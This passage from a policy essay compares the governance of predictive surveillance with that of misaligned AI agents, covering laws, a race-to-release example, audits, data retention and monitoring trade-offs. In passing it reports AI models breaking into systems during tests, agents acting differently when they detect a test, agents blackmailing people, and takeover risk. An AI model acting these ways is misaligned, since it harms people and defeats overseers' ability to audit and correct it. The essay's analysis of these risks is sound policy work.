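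New York's law, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for companies that spend billions on a single data centre. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so neither state's rules are secure.

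International commitments are weaker still. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the companies that did still have to compete with rivals that made no such promises.

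### Opposed interests and a race

The two risks do well on different tests of how easily someone could govern them.

| Test | Predictive systems | Misaligned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the system? | Often not, if police or intelligence agencies run it | They can see data centres and test models, but cannot read a model's goals reliably |
| Can anyone measure the harm? | Wrongful detentions, yes, but fear and self-censorship only roughly | Break-ins, yes, but not the chance of a takeover |
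| Are there few actors to regulate? | No, there are thousands of agencies, companies and data brokers | Yes for the most advanced models, until someone publishes the weights |
| Is there a known remedy? | Yes, such as warrants, deletion and bans | Only in part, such as isolation and limited access |
| Do powerful people want the remedy? | Often not, because surveillance serves them | Yes, but not if rivals would overtake them |
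| Can people undo the damage? | Often, while courts and elections still work | Yes after a small incident, but not after extinction |

The most important difference is in the row on powerful people. In an example with invented payoffs, two developers each choose between releasing a risky model now and delaying it for more tests. Each gets 3 if both delay and 2 if both release. If only one releases, that developer gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other does, each does better by releasing, so both release and get 2, although both would prefer 3. With a penalty of more than 1 for releasing early, releasing would yield less than 3 if the other developer delays and less than 1 if the other releases, so both would delay and get 3.

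Developers might therefore welcome a rule that binds all of them, and several supported Amodei's call for a worldwide slowdown. By contrast, a ruler who uses surveillance to stay in power already has what he wants and does not need a rule to free him from a race. Someone else, such as a court, an opposition party or his own officials, has to be strong enough to stop him. This suggests that agents are easier to govern, provided that a regulator can verify who has delayed and the developers agree about the danger. In practice, the developer in the lead may gain more from releasing than the example assumes, and one that thinks takeover is a fantasy will see no reason to wait.

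The strongest reason to think surveillance is easier to govern is that its remedies are known to work when governments adopt them. If an agency deletes a database, nobody can use that copy to find protesters. Delaying an AI model achieves much less unless researchers use the time to learn how to make it safe, and they don't know how long that will take. The expected benefit of a measure is roughly:

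benefit = P(adopted) × P(obeyed) × reduction in risk if obeyed

Suppose that strict limits on police data would halve the risk of entrenched rule if obeyed, but have a 20% chance of becoming law and then a 50% chance of the government obeying them. The expected reduction in that risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. If compulsory outside testing of advanced models had a 50% chance of becoming law and then an 80% chance of being obeyed, but would cut the risk from misaligned agents by an eighth if obeyed, the expected reduction would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.125, which is also 5%.

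These hypothetical measures are equally tractable, but they need different help. Campaigners who doubled the chance of either becoming law would double its expected value, though for the testing law this would mean making adoption certain. Researchers who made the tests twice as good would also double the testing law's expected value, without any lobbying. The data limits depend more on campaigning, because research would not make a government that benefits from surveillance want to give it up.

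Both risks are easier to govern early. Courts could end SyRI because Dutch officials obey them. Legal remedies for surveillance are therefore most reliable in countries where entrenched rule is currently least likely. They are still worth adopting there because a later government may be worse, but they do little for people in Xinjiang. Rules for AI agents also need to be in place early, because regulators cannot recall a model once its weights are public.

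### Measures that help with both risks

Limits on how long organisations keep personal data reduce both risks. An agency that deletes location records after 30 days instead of five years holds about a sixtieth as many. A hostile government that takes over the records, as happened with the Dutch register in 1940, would then have less to search, and so would an AI agent that breaks in to find someone to blackmail.

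A sensible law would make companies delete records about people quickly but keep logs of their AI agents' actions for much longer. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching old test records, and it might never have known about one from January if it had deleted such records after 30 days. The two kinds of record overlap when an agent works with someone's emails or medical files, so the logs might record that the agent opened a file without copying its contents.

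Outside audits can also help govern both risks. An auditor can compare a scoring system's forecasts with what people later did, and check whether it wrongly flags some groups more than others. For an agent, the auditor can run tests, inspect the developer's security and search the logs for break-ins that the company missed. Audits work better on scoring systems, because an agent, unlike a scoring system, may behave differently when it detects a test. Both kinds of audit require access that the organisation cannot withdraw after a bad report, and national-security exemptions often prevent such access.

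Organisations can also limit what any one user or program can access. If a police database's software blocks searches without a warrant, neither a corrupt officer nor a misaligned agent can easily search everyone. Requiring a human to authorise each arrest would slow a crackdown and keep agents from taking over the police. Protecting whistleblowers also helps, since outsiders learned about Geedge's plans from leaked documents and may need employees to tell them about a dangerous model.

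### Measures that reduce one risk and increase the other

Monitoring the people who use AI could stop some of them from using agents as weapons, but it would also create a record of their private thoughts, because people ask chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. Suppose a company has 500 million users, of whom 500 are dangerous, and its software catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 495 dangerous people and about 500,000 innocent ones. If the company sent all these names to the police, it would create the kind of suspect list that critics of surveillance fear.

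The company could limit the damage by reviewing the flags itself, deleting those it cleared, and giving a conversation to the police only if they had a warrant or someone was in immediate danger. It could also monitor what agents do rather than what people say. An agent that tries to break into a stranger's computer is suspicious whatever its user believes about the government. Monitoring agents would miss people who only want dangerous information, but it would address misaligned agents more directly, because their users may have done nothing wrong.

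Restricting advanced AI to a few licensed developers involves a similar trade-off. Inspectors could watch five companies more closely than 500, and the companies would find it easier to agree on a delay. But a government that controlled those five would also control the best tools for surveillance and policing, and people would have few alternatives if it abused them. Licences would be safer if courts could review them and no single official could revoke them. The Pentagon's attempt to punish a supplier makes these safeguards more important.

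The Pentagon case also raises the question of who can change a model already in use. The appeal court treated Anthropic's ability to update Claude as a security risk, because the company might use it to block work that the department considered lawful. A developer needs the same ability to repair a misaligned model or switch it off. Taking that ability away would stop a private company from overruling the armed forces, but it would also remove a check on surveillance and make a dangerous fault harder to correct. An independent regulator could hold the power instead, but the AI Act exempts purely military systems, so it cannot provide a regulator for them.
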